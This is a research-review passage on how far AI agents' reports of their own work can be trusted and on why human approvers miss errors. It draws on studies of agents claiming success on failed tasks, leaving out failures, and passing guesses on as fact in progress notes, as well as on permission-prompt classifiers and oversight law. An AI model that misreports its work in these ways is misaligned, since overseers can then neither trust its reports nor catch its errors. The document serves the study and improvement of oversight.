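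Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42% for reports selected this way. Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Claims that the annotators could not settle did not count as unfaithful, which lowers the figure. The sample included one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session, and the researchers do not offer 37% as an estimate for the whole collection. The developers were volunteers working on public projects. The percentage also treats all errors alike, so a wrong to-do count weighs as much as a fix that never reached the live service.

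Leith's study gives a second estimate from a single project, a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks. Two AI systems checked a large sample of the statements in Claude's 678 responses against the code and the project's history, and a person reviewed 400 of the verdicts and mostly agreed. Simple factual statements were right 94.3% of the time, explanations of how something worked 91.1%, and diagnoses of a cause 89.3%. But 21.6% to 23.0% of responses contained at least one error, depending on the scorer.

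These figures are compatible because a response usually contains several statements. If each is right 94.3% of the time and errors are independent, a response with four statements has a 21% chance of containing an error. One with 20 statements, about the length of a full Friday report, has a 69% chance. A manager can therefore find that nearly every line she checks is right, even though most of the reports she receives contain an error.

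### What reports leave out

Xu and colleagues measured omissions by testing what a reader could learn from an agent's reports. Their agents worked on 37 programming tasks, each in four stages: investigate the problem, fix it, test the fix, and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record and wrote questions about them, such as what had failed or what risk remained. Another copy of the model answered the questions twice, once from the reports written so far and once from the full record. A separate run of the model graded the answers.

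Over 4,799 questions, the reader recovered 92.7% of the facts from the full record and 52.0% from the reports. Someone who had only the reports could not answer about half the questions, though this doesn't mean that 48% of what the reports contained was false. A reader given everything shown on the agent's terminal, including command output, recovered 73.6% of the facts, but that text was about four times as long.

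The gap remained even when the agent fixed the problem. Hidden tests confirmed the fix in 30 tasks, and at the end of those tasks the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the record, a gap of 34.8 points. By then the user had explicitly asked the agents to assess the remaining risks, so the agents had a clear opportunity to mention them.

A summary has to leave things out, and many facts in a log are of no use to a supervisor. To test whether this explained the gap, Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor's decisions. On the questions that both labeled relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points. The researchers also had a model that could see the full record rewrite the reports at about the same length, which raised recovery by about eight points. So the original reports could have conveyed more in the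 same space, but brevity may account for much of the remaining gap.

Two people examined a sample of the facts that the reader had failed to recover. They estimated that the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of this information in too little detail and left out 34% to 42% entirely. For example, one report mentioned a test using a fake version of a database program. It did not mention that the agent had written two scripts, one to capture the settings passed to the program and one to run it with and without a password, so the reader could not work out what the agent had tested.

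If the Friday report contains the line "some deliveries could not be matched", the manager knows that something went wrong but not what to do about it. If it reads "the supplier's note lists 48 boxes of gloves for Tuesday, and the table has no delivery", she can check that claim and send someone to the loading bays.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 99 facts that the reports had mentioned too vaguely. Adding another mention made no detectable difference, while adding supporting evidence raised recovery by 18.9 points over the mention alone. They chose the evidence knowing the correct answers, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Their comparison of summaries appended to the reports is a fairer test. A free-form summary raised recovery only from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary that had to cover chosen categories of fact raised it to 68.6%, but was more than three times as long.

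The agents could also answer 93.6% of the questions when asked directly. The manager could therefore get much of the missing information by asking, but she has to know what to ask. A fixed set of weekly questions would help, such as which actions failed, what the agent assumed and what nobody has checked, although the answers would still be the agent's account.

All the readers in this study were models, so the figures may differ for people. The 37 tasks were not a random sample, and easier ones were overrepresented. In a larger set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points. One model extracted the facts, wrote the questions and answered them, so its tendencies could also have shaped the result. However, separate measurements with another model gave a similar gap of 39.8 points.

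### Success claimed for a failed task

Yang and colleagues checked claims against the agent's records, while Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, checked them against the state of a simulated world. The study uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and software checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated personal apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments.

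The false-success rate depends heavily on what one divides by. The second, third and fifth rates below are calculated from Advani's counts.

| Benchmark | False successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 616 | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| tau2-bench | 616 | 9,876 runs, failed or not | 6.2% |
| tau2-bench | 616 | 8,762 runs that succeeded or falsely claimed to | 7.0% |
| AppWorld | 1,425 | 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an outcome | 75.8% |
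| AppWorld | 1,425 | 2,014 runs in which the agent recorded success | 70.8% |

A manager who reads "done" wants to know how often "done" is wrong. In tau2-bench the answer is about 7%, if every successful run ended with a claim of success and none of the 361 ambiguous failures did. In AppWorld it is about 71%. The main reason for the difference is that the AppWorld agents failed far more often. If a share f of tasks fail, and the agent reports a share s of those failures as successes, then the share of its success claims that are false is

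fs / (fs + 1 − f).

In tau2-bench, f was about 18%, and among the AppWorld runs with a recorded outcome it was about 76%. If the warehouse agent failed to place only 2% of its orders but reported 36% of those failures as successes, 0.7% of its claims would be false. At 60 orders a week, that would still be about 22 missing orders a year that the agent had reported as placed.

The tau2-bench runs used eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview and Qwen3.5-397B, and GLM-5. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These percentages do not rank the models by overall reliability, because a model that seldom fails could have a high share but make few false claims. The AppWorld runs used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3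 and DeepSeekCoder), and their shares ranged from 67% to 89%. Later models may have different rates on both benchmarks.

Advani classified the tau2-bench failures by looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot" in the agent's last message. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The AppWorld figures don't depend on wording, because those agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database. But two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The 75.8% figure therefore applies only to agents that sometimes admitted failure.

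False successes made up 45% of the tau2-bench failures in the airline tasks and nearly half in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this may have suppressed false claims, but treats the explanation as a hypothesis because telecoms was the only domain with this feature and produced just 15 false successes.

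Customer service is closer to the warehouse agent's work than programming is, though the customers here were simulated. None of these studies covers stock records. Claims about software are also unusually easy to check, since a user can restart a server and see what happens. A false claim about a shelf in another building may go unchallenged for much longer.

### Whether misreporting is growing

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model flagged 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, broke instructions in 38.33% and misread the developer's intentions in 26.95%. These are percentages of the episodes in which a developer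 objected, not of all sessions or all reports by agents.

The share of episodes involving misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, and the rise was statistically significant for all sessions combined. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents that developers run from a command line, both shares rose, but neither rise was significant. Part of the overall increase could come from command-line sessions becoming more common later in the period, since misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in editors. If command-line episodes went from 10% to 60% of the total, the overall share would rise from about 21% to 24% even if neither kind of agent had changed.

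Objections of all kinds per user message also fell over those months, so misreporting may have made up a larger share of them without becoming more frequent. Yang and colleagues cite this study when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, but its trend data are too weak to establish that.

The logs show only the problems that developers noticed and objected to in writing. If agents took on longer tasks and their users checked less, false reports could become more common while objections fell. Users who had become suspicious might object more even if the reports had improved. The two studies are also not independent. Tang's team included SWE-chat in their data, and Yang's team started from their annotations to find the disputed claims, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

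### Causes and conjecture

Logs often show how an agent arrived at a false claim, for example by filtering out error messages or using a health check from the wrong version. In 56 of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of an effect it did not establish. Advani found that in false successes in AppWorld, the agent had often only made requests that read information before claiming to have finished. The model with the highest false-success rate in tau2-bench also wrote the longest reasoning before its false claims. In that reasoning, it tended to argue that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

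Tang and colleagues could not determine from the log what caused nearly half the misreporting episodes. They suggest training as one possible explanation. During training, developers adjust a model to produce more of the outputs that score well. Automated tests can score code, but the accuracy of a report is harder to score. If a confident "all done" scores as well as an honest account of half-finished work, training does little to make the honest account more likely.

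This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by training models under different scoring rules and comparing their reports. Yang and colleagues mention a related case, in which a model trained to simulate an agent's surroundings learned to insert assurances of success. The AI judges responded to the confident wording, so the model's scores rose although its accuracy did not. That model was predicting tool output rather than reporting on its own work, so the case shows only that training can produce unfounded assurances.

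A false claim is also not evidence that an agent intended to deceive. In the database repair, the agent found the fault only when it re-read the code after the complaint. An agent's later admission does not prove that it knew the truth earlier. Agents could answer 93.6% of questions on request, but this does not prove that they were hiding anything, because the information was in the session and nobody had asked for it. The manager needs to catch a false report whatever caused it, though the cause would matter to anyone trying to train a better model.

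### How a wrong report becomes the next starting point

An agent that begins a new session usually knows about earlier work only through the files and notes it receives. People who use agents for long projects therefore have them write progress notes for the next session. In the to-do case, the agent had put the wrong total into such a file. The user happened to ask how six items had become 14, and the agent recounted and corrected the file. If the user hadn't asked, the next session could have accepted 14 as fact.

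Suppose the warehouse agent writes in Friday's notes that it had aisle 12 recounted, although its log contains no recount. Anyone who compared the notes with the log that day would find the error. On Monday, a new session reads the notes, leaves aisle 12 off the week's counting list and tells the manager that the aisle is up to date. Checking this report against the new session's records would miss the error, because those records include Friday's notes. To find it, somebody would have to go back to last week's log or count the aisle.

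Agents can also overstate the certainty of claims they receive from other agents. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent investigating why a program played no sound asked a helper agent, which suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The main agent then told the user that this component produces a stream without audio, although nothing in the records had established that it was the cause. If that sentence had gone into the project's notes, an agent in a later session could not have told that it began as a guess.

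Nobody has measured how often false claims carry over from one session to later ones. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions contained an objection of some kind when the previous session on the same project had one, compared with 33.6% when it did not. Errors carried forward in notes could contribute to this difference, but so could difficult projects and developers who complain readily. Yang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether false claims spread into later work.

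They recommend that progress notes give the evidence for each result and list unfinished checks separately, although they have not tested whether this helps. The warehouse agent's notes could cite the log entry for every claimed action, as in "Aisle 12 recounted Thursday, log entry 4,417." The next session could then look up the entry and, if it records something else, put the aisle back on the counting list. This would not protect against a note that was correct when written but has since gone out of date.

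## Why human reviewers pass plausible errors

A mistaken order or a false line in a report does most of its damage after somebody accepts it. The warehouse manager approves every order above £2,000 before it goes out, so if the agent proposes 4,000 boxes of gloves instead of 400, the number appears on her screen, but she may still approve it. "Automation bias" and "approval fatigue" describe this behaviour without explaining it. It has at least five possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

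### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from 7 August, reports an experiment on permission prompts, the messages in which an agent asks a person to approve its next action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

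The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may already have been in the habit of approving, since people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use.

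The exact figures are doubtful, partly because the company was about to make the classifier its default and had an interest in the result. If the dangerous commands resembled those it had designed the classifier to stop, 89% is too favourable. The testers were not working in their own code, and might have read more carefully if their own databases had been at risk, although knowing that they were being evaluated should also have made them more careful. The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison needs the number of harmless actions that the testers and the classifier each stopped.

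In an earlier company test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, or about nine, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% it missed in the later experiment. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they can't be used to estimate how often people would have missed the same actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

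Data from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weak evidence, because a model graded the harm and users mostly chose their own mode, so the difference could reflect the kind of work people did in each.

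The programmer Simon Willison responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through. His reading seems right. The objections make the size of the gap uncertain, but only a very large bias would remove a gap of 75 percentage points.

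### Fluent output removes the usual signs of error

A clerk who is unsure about a delivery writes "48?" or leaves the box empty. The agent's entry of 48 looks the same whether it read the number on a delivery note or inferred it. The banker who told Zuboff about his "smell for errors" had lost similar signs of uncertainty.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured which errors people notice. In their experiment, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a figure that, "according to the AI", gave the emissions for a certain year, and the participant judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Everyone saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the score,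 and four of those seven had wrong figures.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as confused digits. They caught about 77% when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. When the figure was wrong only under the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen, they caught 31%. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so nothing about the wrong ones seems to have made them slow down. There were at most seven wrong figures across all error types, so the difficulty of particular tables may explain part of the difference in catch rates.

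People's confidence can also rise without any improvement in the answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which followed hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

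In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw contrasts the chatbot with human experts, whose hesitations and qualifications prompt listeners to question them. This explanation is plausible, but he and Nave did not compare a fluent chatbot with a hesitant one. José Daniel Sánchez, who reviewed the research on doctors, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias, so *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) treats this as only a reasonable concern.

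### Errors are rare, so attention falls

If one in 200 large orders is wrong and the manager reviews 60 a month, she will see a wrong one about every three months. Reading the others carefully leads to the same result as not reading them, and she can't know beforehand which order is wrong.

People rely more on a tool when they have seen it fail less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. From the lowest error rate to the highest, bids fell by 22% while the tool's success rate fell by 44%, so people lowered their bids less than proportionally. The experiment measured willingness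 to use the tool and did not test whether anyone caught its errors.

The participants could also see a summary of the failures. Without one, people may not adjust at all. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones, and both groups judged the next seven about equally well. Three errors in a row should have made people more careful, but nobody told them the figures were wrong, and many probably hadn't noticed.

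### Checking costs more than accepting

A manager can approve an order with one click, but checking it properly might take ten minutes, which costs £4 if the manager earns £24 an hour. If one order in 200 is wrong and a wrong one loses £500 on average, the check saves at most £2.50 per order, so skipping it is sensible. At the same error rate, checking an £8,000 order for made-to-measure shelving that can't be returned saves up to £40. The approval screen has the same button for both, and a manager used to skipping the check on ordinary orders may skip it on the shelving too.

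To test the effect of effort, Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The first group made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, and in the raw results it was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work made people more likely to accept figures, and whether that helps or harms depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

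Lack of time is only part of the problem. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants who had time to check a chatbot's answers mostly did not. Participants given 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but among those who consulted the chatbot, the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% with the time limit and 74.6% without).

Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan shows the doctor where to look, and the doctor may be able to check the spot at a glance. A written diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why GPT-4, a language model, helped physicians so little in a trial where 50 of them worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the model scored 76%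 and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. He presents this explanation as a hypothesis, since the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little.

### The machine's answer comes first

A reviewer who sees a proposed answer before forming her own tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment published in 2023, which Sánchez reviews, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with the first ten all correct to establish trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

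| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The readings had no consequences for patients. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

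A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked for cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. They found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% when they worked with the system. He also cites an experiment in which wrong advice impaired doctors' performance about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice.

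Shaw and Nave compared people solving puzzles with and without a chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, but that figure overstates how often it misled them. Its wrong answers were the obvious ones that many people reach by themselves, and more than half the answers were wrong without any chatbot. The 14-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better estimate of the harm it did.

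### Overruling carries more personal risk than following

If the manager approves a bad order, nobody may ever notice, and if someone does, she can point to the agent's forecast and to the 200 earlier orders that went well. If she refuses a good order and the shelf runs empty, the mistake is hers alone, and everybody sees it within days.

There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. None of the experiments here varied the penalty for a wrong refusal. Anthropic's testers risked no stock shortage by refusing and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so people can pass errors without fearing the consequences of a refusal. The law also does not clearly favour following the machine. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

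An employer can make the risks of approving and refusing more even by requiring a reason for both. If the approval screen demands a reason only when the manager refuses an order, refusing takes her more effort and leaves a record that others can hold against her. Sánchez reports that Daniel Sokol, who writes on medical ethics, recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, and that they give a reason other than that the system gave it.

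### Experiments in which errors are common

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 4 of the 7 that counted |
| Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | About half |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones |
| Permission prompts (Anthropic) | One per session |

Researchers include many errors in their studies because they need enough of them to measure anything. A useful working system makes far fewer, which changes the results.

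Whether relying on a chatbot helps depends on how often it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. If people responded the same way at every error rate, access would raise average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time (14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3)). A system that is right 99% of the time would help these people a great deal on average, but they would still follow most of its errors.

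The error rate also affects how often a refusal is justified. Participants who consulted the chatbot overruled 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, those rates produce 101 justified refusals and about 37 mistaken ones. If only ten are wrong, they produce two justified refusals and 72 mistaken ones. A manager with that record would soon notice that her objections were nearly always unfounded, and she would probably stop raising them.

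For this reason, catch rates from experiments with many errors are more likely to overstate than understate how many errors everyday reviewers catch. Of the four experiments, only the permission-prompt experiment had rare errors, and it had the lowest catch rate. But its task and participants also differed, so these studies can't show how much of the difference comes from rarity.

### What helps

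In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback together helped people catch a chatbot's errors. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, but they overruled 42.3%, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

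Money alone may do little. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. Feedback may therefore have mattered more than payment in the puzzle experiment, though a small prize that nine people in ten will miss is a weaker incentive than payment for every correct answer. Feedback is hard to supply in a warehouse because somebody has to establish the right answer soon after the decision. If 199 orders in 200 are fine, the manager will mostly learn that she was right to approve them, but planting errors among the orders can give her mistakes to learn from.

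Deciding before seeing the machine's answer should reduce anchoring. Sánchez describes good reliance as forming one's own hypotheses first and then treating the system's output as one more piece of evidence, but he offers this as a framework rather than a finding, and none of the experiments described here tested it. Deciding first also roughly doubles the work, so the manager might do it for ten randomly chosen orders a month, writing down her own quantity before she opens the agent's. She would need to take her figures from a source other than the agent's table.

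Explanations may not help reviewers catch these errors. In the puzzle experiment, the chatbot gave a reason with each wrong answer and people still followed most of those answers, though no group saw the answers without reasons for comparison. Sánchez points out that many explanations of an AI system's output are approximations that other software computes afterwards. They can differ from how the system reached its answer, and can raise a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanation "Sales of gloves rose in October" comes from the same records as the order for 4,000 boxes it is meant to justify. A delivery note or a customer's signed contract would give the manager something separate to check.

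Training does not fully protect people from AI errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but deliberately wrong suggestions still worsened their reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

The choice of reviewer may matter more. Participants in the emissions experiment who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, having one person judge whether an output is wrong and another correct it, so that rejecting an output creates no extra work for the reviewer.

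It is unclear whether people catch more errors when they approve whole plans instead of single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more, but bundling alone could produce the same figures. If a plan contained 16 actions and a user objected to each with a probability of 3%, she would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16) without reading any line more carefully. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found an error. And a plan can leave out details that matter, as with the summer restocking that turned into 85 orders.

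### The dispute over mandatory approval

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A stock-keeping agent would ordinarily not count as high-risk.

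These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the reviewer. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and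 to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

Anthropic makes a narrower objection. It opposes requiring approval of every action because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety, and its experiment somewhat supports this view. Its figures also suggest that many people would get around such a rule, since 62% of Claude Code users have at some point told the program to stop asking about at least some of its commands. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which assumes that they pay attention when requests are few and serious. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, and the testers' catch rate was only about 17% even before they had seen many prompts.

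Defenders of mandatory approval can argue that someone testing another person's code is a poor model of a professional who is accountable for the result, and that a classifier can't be held accountable at all. Required approval also gives a person time to object and records who approved the decision. These benefits are real, but they exist whether or not the reviewer catches the error, and Green's point about blame applies most strongly to a reviewer who had no realistic chance of catching it.

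Research on real software projects doesn't settle whether oversight is weakening. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined agent-written code changes that developers had merged into public projects. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share that no human reviewed fell from over 50% towards the steady rate for human-written code, about 14%. The paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if people review more of the changes but review each one less thoroughly.

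Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, that developer was the only person who examined the code. A law requiring "human review" would also have to specify whether the developer counts. If so, a company could comply without anyone else examining the code.

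Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Green's demand for evidence is a reasonable way to test whether oversight is effective. On present evidence, a rule that a person must approve every action would fail that test for long runs of routine prompts. Whether it would pass for a few large decisions is an open question, and much depends on what the reviewer knows. The warehouse manager may know that a big customer is about to leave, which is a good reason for her to see a £9,000 order before it goes out. But she can't tell from the approval screen that 48 boxes of gloves are in the wrong bay, however carefully she reads it.

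## Checking the world itself instead of the system's report

An end-state check compares the state of the world after a task with the state the task should have produced. For the glove order, that means looking for the boxes themselves instead of reading the agent's table.

### Writing the check

The manager first turns the task into a statement that is either true or false, such as "By 5 pm on Thursday, aisle 7 holds at least 48 boxes of work gloves in size 9." "Restock gloves" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether 30 boxes count. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records an invoice in a database. The statement to check is that a new row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists isn't enough, because the agent may have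 created it and failed to fill it in.

Software can't work out such conditions from the agent's request alone, so someone who knows the work has to write them, and should do so before the task starts. The agent shouldn't write them, because it would build any misunderstanding of the task into the check.

The manager then names a source that the agent can't write to, such as a clerk's count of aisle 7. The check should be read-only, so anyone can repeat it without changing anything.

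A check needs a deadline by which the statement must become true and a period for which it must stay true. Checking too early can raise a false alarm, since a supplier's website may take a few minutes to list a new order. If the period is too short, the check can pass a repair that fails an hour later.

Finally, she decides what to do about each possible result, including "unknown", which she may get because the clerk is off sick or the supplier's website is down. An unknown result must never count as a pass. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes reporting failed or unavailable checks as "not verified".

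An action can also succeed without the agent receiving a confirmation. If the connection drops after the agent orders 48 boxes, the order may have gone through, and a second attempt would bring 96. The agent should first look for the order in the supplier's system and reorder only if it isn't there. Both attempts should carry the same reference number, so the supplier can discard the duplicate if the first order arrives late. Mansoor and colleagues found that this combination significantly reduced duplicate actions without much change in the success rate, though they tested it only in simulation, with two tasks and one model.

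### Four kinds of evidence

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several kinds of evidence on the same tasks. The agents used a live data-storage service spread over several sites, where changes take time to travel between sites. One task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived, and another was to delete a file from every site.

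Each task had an agreement modelled on the service-level agreements that companies make with suppliers. It specified a condition, a start time, a deadline, who had to meet the condition and what to do if they didn't. For copying, the size of the file at the target site had to match the size of the original within 30 seconds. A separate program, whose readings the agent never saw, checked the service every three seconds.

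Seven models each attempted the copying task eight times, giving 56 trials without injected faults. Of these, 33 met the agreement and 23 violated it. The agents reported 21 of the 23 violations as complete and failed to report completion in nine of the 33 successful trials. In another 56 trials, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds so that no copy could arrive in time.

The table gives the number of violations that a person relying on each kind of evidence would have accepted.

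| Evidence | What it misses | Copying, no fault (23 violations) | Copying, delayed (56 violations) | Deleting (16 violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Whatever the agent misread or never checked | 21 | 37 | 12 |
| A log without failed calls or health alarms | Calls that succeed without producing the result | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| One reading of the end state when the agent reports | Changes after the reading, and whether the result came in time | 1 | 0 | 9 |
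| Readings continued to the deadline | Changes after the deadline, and anything outside the stated condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the researchers used those readings to decide which trials were violations, but the other rows are real comparisons. When transfers were slow, the log was even more misleading than the agents' reports. Every component was working and the calls had succeeded, but the copies had not arrived.

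A command can also return a success code without doing anything. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 commands that ask a question before acting. With the input closed, so that nobody could answer, 18 of them (11.5%) returned a success code without performing the requested action. For example, a command that asks before deleting each file left the files in place. The sample included only commands that ask questions, so the rate among ordinary commands is presumably much lower. The opposite error can be worse. In one of the paper's examples, a script asked for confirmation, got no answer because the input was closed, and dropped the database anyway. The agent then reported that the rows were "still present".

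For copying, one reading of the end state worked almost as well as continued readings, wrongly accepting only one trial, but for deletion it accepted nine of the 16 violations. The study counted an agreement as met if a single reading before the deadline was satisfactory, so those nine readings must have come too late or tested less than the full condition, for instance by confirming that the file had left its folder but not that every site had erased its data.

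The number of violations also depends on the deadline. In 19 of the 23 copying violations, the file never arrived while the researchers were watching, and in the other four it arrived late. On the researchers' figures, a 20-second deadline would have produced 41 violations, and a 10-second deadline would have failed all 56 trials. A manager who sets a deadline shorter than the supplier's normal delivery time will keep getting alarms about orders that are on their way.

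### How an agent can look and still be wrong

In 20 of the 21 false reports of copying, the agent had read something back from the service before claiming success. In six cases it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. In five it mistook the successful submission of the transfer for the file's arrival, and in four it read the total size of the folder instead of the size of the file. The researchers classed another five as copies that did arrive, but after the deadline. (They count only four late arrivals elsewhere in the paper, so one of these may belong in another group.)

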